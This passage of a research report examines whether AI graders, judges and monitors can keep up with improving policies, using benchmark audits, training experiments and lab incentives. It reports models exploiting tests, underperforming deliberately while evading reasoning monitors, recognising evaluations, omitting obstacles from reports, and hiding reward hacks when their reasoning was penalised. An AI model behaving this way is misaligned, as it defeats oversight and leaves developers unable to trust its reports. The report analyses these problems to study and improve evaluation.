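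This result is consistent with the fall on SWE-bench Pro. But six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to add that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The company also reports that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning and, according to OpenAI, was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected.

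The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, continued this trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), reports that the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

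Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean developers are falling behind, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them. That is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it, since a model may recognize a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. To find out whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, developers need tests that models can't distinguish from ordinary use, and these become harder to build as models improve.

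Hidden reasoning is unlikely to explain GPT-6 Astra's result on SWE-bench Pro. If the model had kept exploiting the tests but concealed its intentions, the auditors should have classified its violations as other unearned passes, a category that requires no evidence of intent. Only 4% of its passes were in that category. The auditors also had records of the commands it ran, which show what it looked up, whatever reasons it gave. However, these records can't distinguish a model that behaved well because it recognized the benchmark from one that behaves well everywhere.

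### From finished models to graders in training

All these rates describe finished models on tests that give them no reward. METR interprets exploitation on its tests as evidence of what a model learned in training, where exploits did earn reward. This evidence is indirect, because laboratories train models with different tasks and graders from those in the tests, and often train them further to correct unwanted behavior. A low rate could mean that exploitation was rare throughout training, or that it was common until developers corrected it.

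Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining to estimate the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly by imitating examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned only by reinforcement learning. The exploit rate was 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, with a similar difference on all four kinds of task. Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but not a clean test of reinforcement learning, because the models' post-training differed in other ways too.

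Thaman also reports that, for each of four developers, models that relied more heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher exploit rates. This evidence is weaker because the comparison puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the reinforcement learning side and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the other, although both were trained with reinforcement learning. The low rates for the newer Claude models suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce frequent exploitation.

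A few results come from training itself. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, trained o3 to hold certain beliefs about what its users, its developers and its grader preferred. When human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences, o3 favored the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. Luo and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reported agents looking for answers in unintended ways during its production training. These findings show that policies exploit graders in training, but they don't show whether each generation does it more than the last.

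To show whether newer models game their graders more often, a laboratory would have to recheck a sample of the attempts its graders rewarded, using a stricter evaluator or human experts, and report, for several successive models, what share didn't deserve the reward. It would also have to report how difficult the tasks were and what the policy could access. Laboratories rarely publish any of this. Benchmarks can't replace this data, because a laboratory's private graders may be much stricter than a public test suite, or may have weaknesses that no outsider has looked for.

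## Can evaluators be updated as fast as policies improve?

Training changes a policy at every step, but developers often freeze its evaluator before training begins. A reward model or AI judge learns from a fixed set of answers, and an improving policy writes answers that resemble them less and less, so the skill gap can widen. *It Takes Two* reported that reward models disagreed with human preferences on 35% of a policy's answers, and that improving the policy and the reward model separately eventually stopped improving training results. Developers can update the evaluator, but each update takes time and needs new information about which answers are good.

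### Old judges and newer models

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how quickly judges go out of date. They tested nine open models on olympiad-style mathematics problems and split them into a weaker group of four older models, which solved 17% to 26% in one attempt, and a stronger group of five mostly newer ones, which solved 42% to 50%. A judge's task was to pick the right answer from a pair, one right and one wrong, written by the same model. The researchers trained three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, on the weaker group's answers, using three training methods for each.

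All nine resulting judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of this drop may be because stronger models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to catch. To isolate the effect of outdated training data, Singh and colleagues trained a second set of judges on the newer models' answers and tested both sets on the same answers from newer models. The second set was more accurate in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. These judges also remained usable on the older models' answers, with accuracy ranging from 3.3 points below the first set's to 2.1 points above.

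Developers can also continue training an old judge on newer answers instead of starting again. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO, one of the three training methods.

| Judge | Gain on newer answers from training a new judge | Gain from updating the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0 points | 3.7 points |
| Ministral-8B | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-24B | 4.4 | 3.7 |

Judges had trouble with new questions as well as new answers. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they were less accurate on unfamiliar questions than on new answers to questions from their training, by up to 10.2 points. Developers who give a stronger policy harder tasks may therefore have to update the judge to handle both the new questions and the policy's new answers.

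The newer models in this study had not been trained against the judges, and a judge could lose accuracy faster when grading a policy that had been trained against it. Singh and colleagues also had an answer key to label the new answers, which makes updating the judges much easier than it would be for essays or research plans.

### What each round of retraining adds

Gao and colleagues used their scaling law to estimate the benefit of retraining a reward model during a run. Under that law, a policy that moves a distance *d* from its starting point has a gold reward of *d*(α − β log *d*). Suppose developers divide this distance into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh human comparisons before each one. A single round then adds

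(*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*))

Because log(*d*/*k*) equals log *d* − log *k*, the total over *k* rounds is

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

Retraining therefore adds β*d* log *k* to the gold reward. The table uses invented values of α = 1, β = 0.5 and *d* = 6, where this *d* corresponds to a KL divergence of 36 nats.

| Rounds | Final gold reward | Gain over one fewer round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | |
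| 2 | 2.70 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 3.92 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 4.78 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 5.45 | 0.67 |

Each extra round adds less because the total distance is fixed. If developers instead let the policy keep moving and retrained the reward model each time gold reward peaked, every round would cover the same distance and add the same amount, 1.36 with these values. Under this formula, an evaluator updated often enough could keep up indefinitely.

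That conclusion assumes that the distances covered in successive rounds add up and that α and β stay the same between rounds. The second assumption seems doubtful if a stronger policy makes mistakes that are harder to detect, because β would then probably rise and each round would add less. The formula also fails for very short rounds, since it implies that developers could obtain unlimited reward by retraining often enough. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail below some minimum distance, which they did not determine.

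Retraining doesn't repair the part of the error captured by α, which includes random noise in the reward model. A new reward model trained on equally noisy data has the same problem. The formula also leaves out mistakes by the people who supply the labels. In an older experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. If people are fooled, the next reward model learns the same mistake from their new labels.

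Each round of updating the evaluator also requires a minimum amount of work. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and larger reward models did not need many fewer. People can label the new answers only after the policy has written them, so developers must either pause training or continue with the old evaluator while they wait.

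### The Qwen Team's argument

In *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), the Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward function can stay effective as a policy becomes more capable. People rarely state everything they want from software, and they often notice what they left out only after seeing a bad result. Any evaluator is therefore a proxy that training will exploit, and the team concludes that developers must keep rebuilding it as the policy improves.

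The team judges evaluators by three qualities. *Scalability* is whether an evaluator can produce as many scores as training needs. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's intent the scores reflect. *Robustness* is whether the scores stay faithful on unusual answers and when a policy is trained to raise them. The team says the common evaluators each lack one of these qualities.

| Evaluator | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
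|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Yes | No, they cover little of the intent | Relatively |
| AI judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The argument is weaker where people can state exactly what they want, as with a proof checker and a sound specification. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can settle every question about what programs do. But the theorem applies equally to programs written by weak and strong policies, so it can't explain why an evaluator would get worse over time. The team's experience with four kinds of evaluator, each for a different type of programming task, supports the argument better.

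### A monitor for software tests

The Qwen Team had deleted later changes from each project's stored history in its bug-fixing tasks and disabled internet access where it wasn't needed, but policies still found ways to look up solutions. The tests couldn't detect this because they checked only the finished program.

The team therefore added a monitor that checks the record of each attempt, including the policy's commands, network connections and edits, against a list of known shortcuts, such as opening the original repair on GitHub. A match lowers the reward. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer inspects recent attempts, giving priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team then adds any recurring new shortcuts to the list.

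| Benchmark | Clean passes, without monitor | Clean passes, with monitor | Shortcut passes, without monitor | Shortcut passes, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% | 65.0% | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 66.3% | 23.8% | 0.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% | 50.3% | 20.6% | 0.1% |

On average, the monitor cut passes obtained by shortcuts from 28.57% to 0.56% and raised clean passes from 40.22% to 60.53%. In the run without the monitor, clean passes fell sharply late in training, while the overall pass rate could still rise. The monitored policy passed fewer tests overall, 61% compared with 69%, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the wrong policy.

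These figures count any pass that doesn't trigger the monitor as "clean", even if it used a shortcut missing from the monitor's list. Training also rewards the policy for avoiding the shortcuts on the list. Regular reviews reduce this problem, but the AI reviewer can overlook shortcuts too. Retesting both policies without internet access or stored history, as Cursor did with released models, would give a more independent measure.

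The agent that the team used to check tasks before training found faults in an unusually large share of the tasks one policy never solved. As policies improve, some of the remaining "hard" problems may therefore turn out to be errors in the evaluator.

### Judges that operate a web page

A web page can run without errors and still look bad or have buttons that do nothing. The first judge was a static one that read the code and looked at screenshots. It ranked eight models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Reinforcement learning depends on individual scores, so a judge can rank models well and still train a policy badly. Policies trained against static judges learned to raise their scores by padding their pages with more and more code.

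The team then built a judge that operates the page. One model plans a full sequence of clicks, key presses and form entries, a program carries them out in a live browser, and another model scores the recording together with the code. Planning the whole sequence in advance takes less compute than choosing each action after seeing the last result, and it keeps one error from leading to more. Policies trained against this judge scored higher on test tasks, and their code length stayed stable. Padding no longer raised scores because extra code that does nothing leaves the page's behavior unchanged.

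In a separate trial, the interactive judge selected the best of four pages for further training. An intermediate version of Qwen-Plus improved from 78 to 84 in human evaluation. These gains came from showing the evaluator different evidence rather than retraining it during the run. An evaluator that is harder to exploit may need fewer updates.

### Users and agents as evaluators

User feedback stays current automatically because people respond to whatever the latest policy produces. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 records of its company's engineers working with a coding assistant, and an AI judge labeled each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of replies were rejections and only 3.5% were approvals.

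The team trained the policy directly on these labels, making the work that users approved more probable and the work they rejected less probable. It decided against training a reward model because a fixed one would lose much of the detail and the policy could exploit it. This policy solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for one trained only to imitate the recorded sessions. On an internal benchmark, the scores were 28.1% and 14.8%. But users can reject only the faults they notice, and their replies arrive much more slowly than test results.

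For complete software projects, the team used an agent that turns the specification into a checklist, then inspects and runs the code. Early versions sometimes approved code without running it, or fixed the policy's bugs before grading the code. The agent initially picked the best of up to four projects on 57.9% of tasks. Successive revisions to its instructions raised this to 67.4%, but an even more detailed set of rules lowered it to 59.6%.

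Replacing the model inside the agent also changed its accuracy. With the same instructions, the agent chose the best project 62.6% of the time using Qwen 3.6 Plus, 67.3% using Qwen 3.7 Plus and 70.4% using Claude Opus 4.7. Developers can therefore upgrade this kind of evaluator whenever a better general model appears, without collecting new labels. But the gain between the two Qwen models is uncertain, because results for the newer one varied by about 10 points between runs.

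The benefit to the policy was modest. A model trained on projects the agent approved scored 23.5 on the team's benchmark, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen projects. A model trained on the full unfiltered collection, about twice as many projects, scored 24.8. The team recommends updating the agent along with the policy, but this experiment tested the agent only as a filter for training data.

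### Updating a reward model without new labels

Several methods try to avoid the delay and cost of human labels by taking the training signal from the policy itself. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) alternated between training a policy and a reward model, each with 8 billion parameters. They trained the policy against the current reward model, then trained the reward model to prefer the updated policy's answers to those from before the update.

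The final policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, was 54.1%. A policy trained in rounds against a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, even though it used all the prompts and Shi and colleagues set aside a third of them for the reward model. The reward model's RewardBench score rose from 84.7 to 87.0, almost entirely because of better results on reasoning. A different policy, Mistral-7B, reached a win rate of 46.8% when trained with the updated reward model and 42.0% with the original, so the improvement was not specific to one policy.

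The method assumes that newer answers are better, which is false once overoptimization begins. As a safeguard, Shi and colleagues stopped unless the updated policy beat its predecessor on at least 60% of test prompts. But the current reward model determined which answers won, so a policy that exploited the model's errors would also pass this check. They warn that running the method without limit may cause overoptimization.

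*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy produces its next word. Most of the reward model stays frozen. Only its final scoring layer and a small component that reads the hidden states continue to learn, so the researchers describe the added computation as negligible.

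With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and one standard training algorithm, R2M raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating the scoring layer without the policy's hidden states achieved 31.0%, so about half of the gain depended on them. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

R2M's training labels also come from the reward model, which learns to separate the answer it scored highest for each prompt from the one it scored lowest. This can sharpen a preference that is already mostly right, but if the highest-scoring answer is an exploit, the update reinforces the error. Letting the policy's hidden states influence the reward may also give the policy a new way to raise its score without improving its answers, although the experiments found no sign of this.

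Other methods search for the evaluator's mistakes. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) introduces REFORM, which uses a reward model's scores to steer a language model toward answers that the reward model misjudges. Developers can then use these answers to make the reward model more robust. *ARES* (2026) describes a method that attacks the policy and reward model together and repairs both, while the earlier methods it compares itself with repair only one. Searching for mistakes takes extra computation, and something other than the faulty reward model has to confirm them.

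Common training software gives developers little help with keeping evaluators up to date. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared 14 frameworks for reinforcement learning with language models. All 14 had tools for managing policy updates, and eight had tools for managing tests and other programmed checks. None had tools for managing reward models and AI judges, such as ways to recalibrate them or track their uncertainty. Large laboratories may have built such tools privately.

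### Penalties that teach concealment

Updating an evaluator to catch a new exploit can teach the policy to hide the exploit instead of giving it up. Google found an example while developing Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google had accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes them.

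During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

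In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty caused the concealment, though the evidence is a single pair of runs. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

The Qwen Team's monitor carries less of this risk because it penalizes actions. A policy can stop writing about a plan to look up a solution, but it can't retrieve the solution without opening a file or a connection that leaves a record. It could still switch to a source that the monitor doesn't recognize, and each penalty pushes it toward doing so. To detect this, developers need a second check outside the reward. If they later add that check to the reward to catch what the monitor misses, they will need another one to measure the result.

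## What do laboratories gain and lose by investing in evaluators?

Keeping an evaluator up to date takes compute, staff and time throughout training, so a laboratory is likely to do it only as far as it is profitable. Better evaluators let a laboratory train models for work it could not previously score, and they prevent some waste. But they also slow development and can lower the scores a laboratory publishes. These incentives mostly affect the proxy-gold gap, and they are much stronger for errors that customers notice.

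### New kinds of work

Developers can't reliably train a policy on work they can't score. According to *The Verification Horizon*, they rewrite such tasks to suit an existing checker, drop them, or score only some of the qualities that matter. The policy then trains on problems unlike the open-ended ones that customers bring. A company that can grade open-ended work can train on it and sell the resulting model, which is probably the strongest commercial reason to build better evaluators.

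There may be a lot of work whose results are hard to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. They note that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use easily checked tasks, where progress has been rapid. In their early trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote.

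A shortage of good evaluators would help explain the difference, but agents may also lack skills that no grader could supply. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites work that lists poor choice of problems and missing hands-on laboratory knowledge among the agents' weaknesses. Revenue might also arrive slowly. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. Better drugs designed by a model, for example, would still need clinical trials before they could be sold.

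Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that carry out research, most of them in computing, and recorded what each system's developers had made public. Developers had released the code for twenty systems, but only nine had public random seeds or execution records, which are needed to reproduce a run. Developers also reported checking that the findings were new for only nine systems. Nine systems worked in a closed loop, with no person involved between rounds. Seven of these only repeated runs mechanically, and an eighth relied on its developers' word that its results were sound. The ninth, which predates language-model agents, was the only one with an externally validated check inside its loop. These figures are approximate, because a second reader often disagreed about autonomy and novelty checks, and developers may have run checks that they didn't publish.

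The survey's successful examples had a checker from the start. FunSearch, for instance, runs every program its language model proposes through an automatic evaluator and has produced new mathematical results. By contrast, when GPT-4 graded the output of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent built on GPT-4, it couldn't reliably separate correct results from flawed ones. A customer would have to recheck such results, which removes much of the reason to pay for them.

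Some investments in grading bring benefits sooner. The Qwen Team used its browser-operating judge in the full training pipeline for Qwen-Max. At its release, Qwen3.7-Max ranked fourth on Code Arena, a web development leaderboard, behind only Claude models. The ranking reflects everything the team did, so it doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

### Compute spent on bad rewards

Faulty tasks waste compute because the policy attempts them without getting a trustworthy reward. When the Qwen Team used an agent to remove such tasks before training, the policy improved on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but did about as well as before on SWE-bench Verified. A company that advertised only its Verified score would have seen no benefit from the work. The agent also made mistakes. Its best version scored 81% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, when deciding whether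 a task's tests matched its instructions.

Closing off shortcuts can also save compute. After restricting access to project histories and the internet, the team counted how often one policy still tried shortcuts and how often those attempts passed the tests.

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Looking up an outside fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
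| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting the program to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the grading software | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Most of these behaviors were correlated with a lower chance of passing, but they may not have caused it, since a policy may use them mainly on problems it is already failing. Every attempt still uses compute, and if the shortcut works, the developer has spent that compute making the policy worse.

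### What better grading costs

A judge as large as the policy can use a fifth or more of the computation for each answer, and an agent that investigates the answer uses more. Using more computation doesn't guarantee better grading. When the Qwen Team changed how much its rubric judges reasoned before scoring web pages, the scores changed by less than 0.6 points.

Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect. An engineer can review one program in an afternoon, while a policy may produce thousands in that time. The specialists who could grade a frontier model's hardest work are also the people a laboratory most wants for its own research.

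Stricter grading can make a model look worse. The Qwen Team's monitor against shortcuts, for example, lowered its policy's overall pass rate by eight points. If a company published only that rate, a competitor that did not monitor for shortcuts would rank higher. Buyers could correct for this if they tested models in closed environments, as Cursor did, but most people see only the headline score.

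Release schedules also discourage checking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warns that commercial incentives can start a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90. The newspaper attributes the difference to balancing safety against investors' demand for new models. Anthropic had gone public that month, and its shares had recently fallen below their initial price.

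Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This suggests that a normal schedule can leave a lot of checking undone, though these issues weren't grading errors.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also work in the opposite direction. Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He reports that once a few had done so, other companies almost always became more interested in those practices. This gives laboratories a reason to invest in safety, but only in practices that job candidates can hear about, so an improvement to a private grader would not attract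 recruits unless the company published it.

### Errors that nobody notices

An error hurts a company's business when a customer notices it and complains or cancels, or when a journalist writes about it. If the customer and the grader both miss an error, the company loses little, even if the customer is worse off. Two improvements to a grader can therefore prevent the same number of errors but differ greatly in commercial value, depending on how many of those errors people would have noticed.

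In an invented example, a model makes 200 errors in 10,000 tasks. Users notice 80% of the 100 obvious errors, such as a program that crashes, but only 5% of the 100 hidden ones, such as a security hole or an unsupported claim in a long report.

| | Obvious errors | Hidden errors | All errors | Errors that users notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any improvement | 100 | 100 | 200 | 85 |
| Better grading halves obvious errors | 50 | 100 | 150 | 45 |
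| Better grading halves hidden errors | 100 | 50 | 150 | 82.5 |
| Obvious errors halve, but hidden ones grow by 40% | 50 | 140 | 190 | 47 |

Halving either the obvious errors or the hidden ones prevents 50 errors, but halving the obvious ones cuts complaints by almost half, while halving the hidden ones cuts them by 3%. Hidden errors are also usually harder to grade, so a company that wants satisfied customers will spend its money on the obvious ones.

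The last row shows what can happen when the policy trains against the improved grader. Obvious shortcuts no longer earn a reward, but hidden ones still do, so training may make them more common. Complaints fall by 45% while total errors fall by only 5%. The company would have good reason to think its evaluator was keeping up with the policy. The proxy-gold gap narrows if customer complaints are the gold measure, but hardly changes if the true number of errors is.

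The Qwen Team's records of engineers using a coding assistant show how little of this reaches a developer. After the opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' replies neither approved nor rejected the assistant's work. Such a reply may mean that the work was good or that the engineer had not found the fault yet. The AI judge that labeled the replies was also told to choose "neutral" when in doubt, and it was highly confident about only 19% of the neutral replies, compared with 82% of the rejections.

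Most rejections were for faults that show quickly, with execution errors accounting for 57% and misunderstood requests for 21%. A policy trained on these replies learns to avoid what engineers objected to during the conversation. Faults discovered a month later don't appear in the conversation.

People hired to grade can overlook hidden faults too. The Qwen Team found that its human evaluators tended to prefer web pages that looked impressive but didn't work properly, and that a rubric reduced this tendency. The team's checklists averaged about 26 items per page, of which about 38% concerned function and only 7% were technical. The rest covered content, appearance, layout and ease of use. This is a sensible way to grade a web page for the person who ordered it, but it gives a policy little reward for getting right anything that person won't see.

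Laboratories' reliance on their own models gives them one strong reason to look for hidden errors. The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If AI agents run a company's experiments, a subtle mistake in an analysis can send the company's own research in the wrong direction, which harms the company rather than a customer. But the company won't know that better grading would have been worth the money until it discovers the mistake.

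### Audits and proposed laws

Outside pressure could make hidden errors more expensive, provided that someone outside the company looks for them. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

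- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

None of these commitments mentions the graders that companies use in training. The controls are meant to make sure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor can assess that by testing a model and watching what it does. But to find out whether the model earned its rewards in training, the auditor would need access to the training records and a better grader than the one the company used. Stan points out that the companies have also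 set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

Amodei's proposals for legislation go further, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in laboratories, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and wider measures to pace development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that they would also let the government block training or releases. Risk assessments and outside tests would mostly examine models after training. Embedded evaluators could more easily examine the graders, because Amodei wants them to have access similar to an employee's. With that access, an evaluator could regrade a sample of rewarded answers. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, but having access doesn't guarantee that they will use it to check the graders.

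During the proposed waiting period, a company couldn't use its new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Grading a later model's answers is one way to do that, so the company might have to keep using an older model as the judge unless the law made an exception for evaluation.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller rivals. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the rules would impose fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb. A business that makes many small custom models can't absorb them as easily. For example, a $2 million audit would add 0.02% to the cost of a $10 billion development program but double the cost of a $2 million one.

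How far this objection applies depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's outline concerns frontier models, so a high enough threshold would exempt most small developers. Safety advocates reply that small models also carry risks, especially when users can download and modify them, which supports a lower threshold. Fixed costs favor large companies even without regulation, because a good grader costs about the same to build whether it is used to train one model or ten. Openly released judges such as NVIDIA's reduce that advantage.

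For now, no new law requires laboratories to invest in evaluators. VandeHei and Allen note that eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Congress had passed nothing and the accord had no real enforcement.

### Liability

Companies can already be liable for harm under existing law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should answer for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI regulations should not protect them from liability. Mowshowitz agrees but adds that liability "cannot do the job on its own" because the incentives are misaligned.

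Liability works best when harm is conspicuous and its source is clear, so it gives companies too little reason to prevent hidden errors. Suppose an error does $100 million of harm, spread over many customers, and there is a 5% chance that anyone traces it to the model and wins full compensation. The company's expected cost is $5 million, so it has a financial reason to spend only up to that amount on preventing the error, although prevention is worth $100 million to everyone together.

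The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case concerns what OpenAI's agents did, not how the company graded them in training. But the agents had apparently been looking for information that would help them score well, so OpenAI's training rewards could become relevant to what the company should have foreseen.

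What counts as reasonable care also depends partly on what other companies do. If regrading a sample of training rewards became routine across the industry, a laboratory that skipped it would be easier to fault in court. Because hardly anyone publishes such checks now, a plaintiff has little to compare a company's conduct with.

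## What do researchers predict, and on what assumptions?

Forecasters have made many precise predictions about what AI models will be able to do. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these predictions, covering benchmark results, revenue and the use of AI at work, but not the quality of evaluators. Predictions about evaluators tend to be arguments without dates or probabilities, so they depend heavily on their assumptions.

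### Leike's case for assisted evaluation

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, has long argued that people can supervise stronger models with AI's help. He bases this on the claim that evaluating is often easier than generating. *Lessons from Jan Leike*, a collection of his statements, quotes him as saying that he finds it much easier to judge whether an idea for alignment research is promising than to think of a good one.

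AI assistance could extend this advantage. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike imagines a language model that writes an entire codebase. People would miss many subtle bugs in the code, but if a second model points to a possible bug, confirming it is much easier than finding it would have been. Leike also expects developers to have chances to correct their mistakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying that safeguards can evolve "incrementally with our models."

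Leike's statements from 2026 are more guarded. In January he wrote that researchers were still doing alignment in "easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. In April he wrote on X that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate (Leike, 2026). He said this was why Anthropic had its automated researchers study weak-to-strong supervision. Progress on that problem would let them work on fuzzier ones, where people can provide only weak supervision.

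That project provided some support for his original claim. Wen and colleagues, who include Leike, spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. But they expect that if developers reward agents only for results, the agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

Leike assumes that an assisting model will find the important errors and that a person can confirm them. The first assumption is doubtful if models increasingly make the same mistakes, as Goel and colleagues found. A person who confirms every reported bug may still approve a bad program if neither the model that wrote it nor the assisting model noticed the worst bug.

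### Why others expect evaluators to fall behind

Other researchers doubt that people will be able to confirm the errors that matter. Wentworth thinks most real problems have no easily checked proof that a solution is correct, and the Qwen Team thinks no fixed evaluator of coding agents can stay effective as the agents improve. Evan Hubinger, Leike's colleague at Anthropic, considers most current models fairly well aligned, but argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that alignment is still difficult. Leike's remark about easy mode is compatible with Hubinger's view, so much of the disagreement is about future models.

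Another reason for pessimism is the cost of tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that benchmarks become more expensive to build as models improve. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost roughly $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. Measuring how people perform on 50 new 32-hour tasks, with two specialists per task, would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than $1 million.

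Developers need independent tests like these to find out whether a proxy-gold gap has opened. The METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### How far behind is an older evaluator?

A simple model shows how the speed of progress affects the gap. Suppose the capability of new models doubles every *T* months, and developers build each evaluator from a model *L* months older than the policy. The policy's lead is then

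2^(*L*/*T*)

With a doubling time of four months and a lag of six, the policy is 2.8 times as capable as its evaluator.

| Doubling time | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |

If the doubling time and the lag stay the same, the policy's lead over the evaluator does too, however capable the models become. The lead grows if progress speeds up or if developers keep using an old evaluator. With a four-month doubling time, an evaluator that is six months behind when developers adopt it will be twelve months behind, a factor of 8, if they use it on new policies for another six months.

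By several measures, progress has sped up. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR used to estimate that it doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* calculates a newer rate of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. With a six-month lag, the faster rate raises the lead from a factor of 1.8 to 3.2. Developers would have to cut the lag to about three months to bring the lead back to 1.8.

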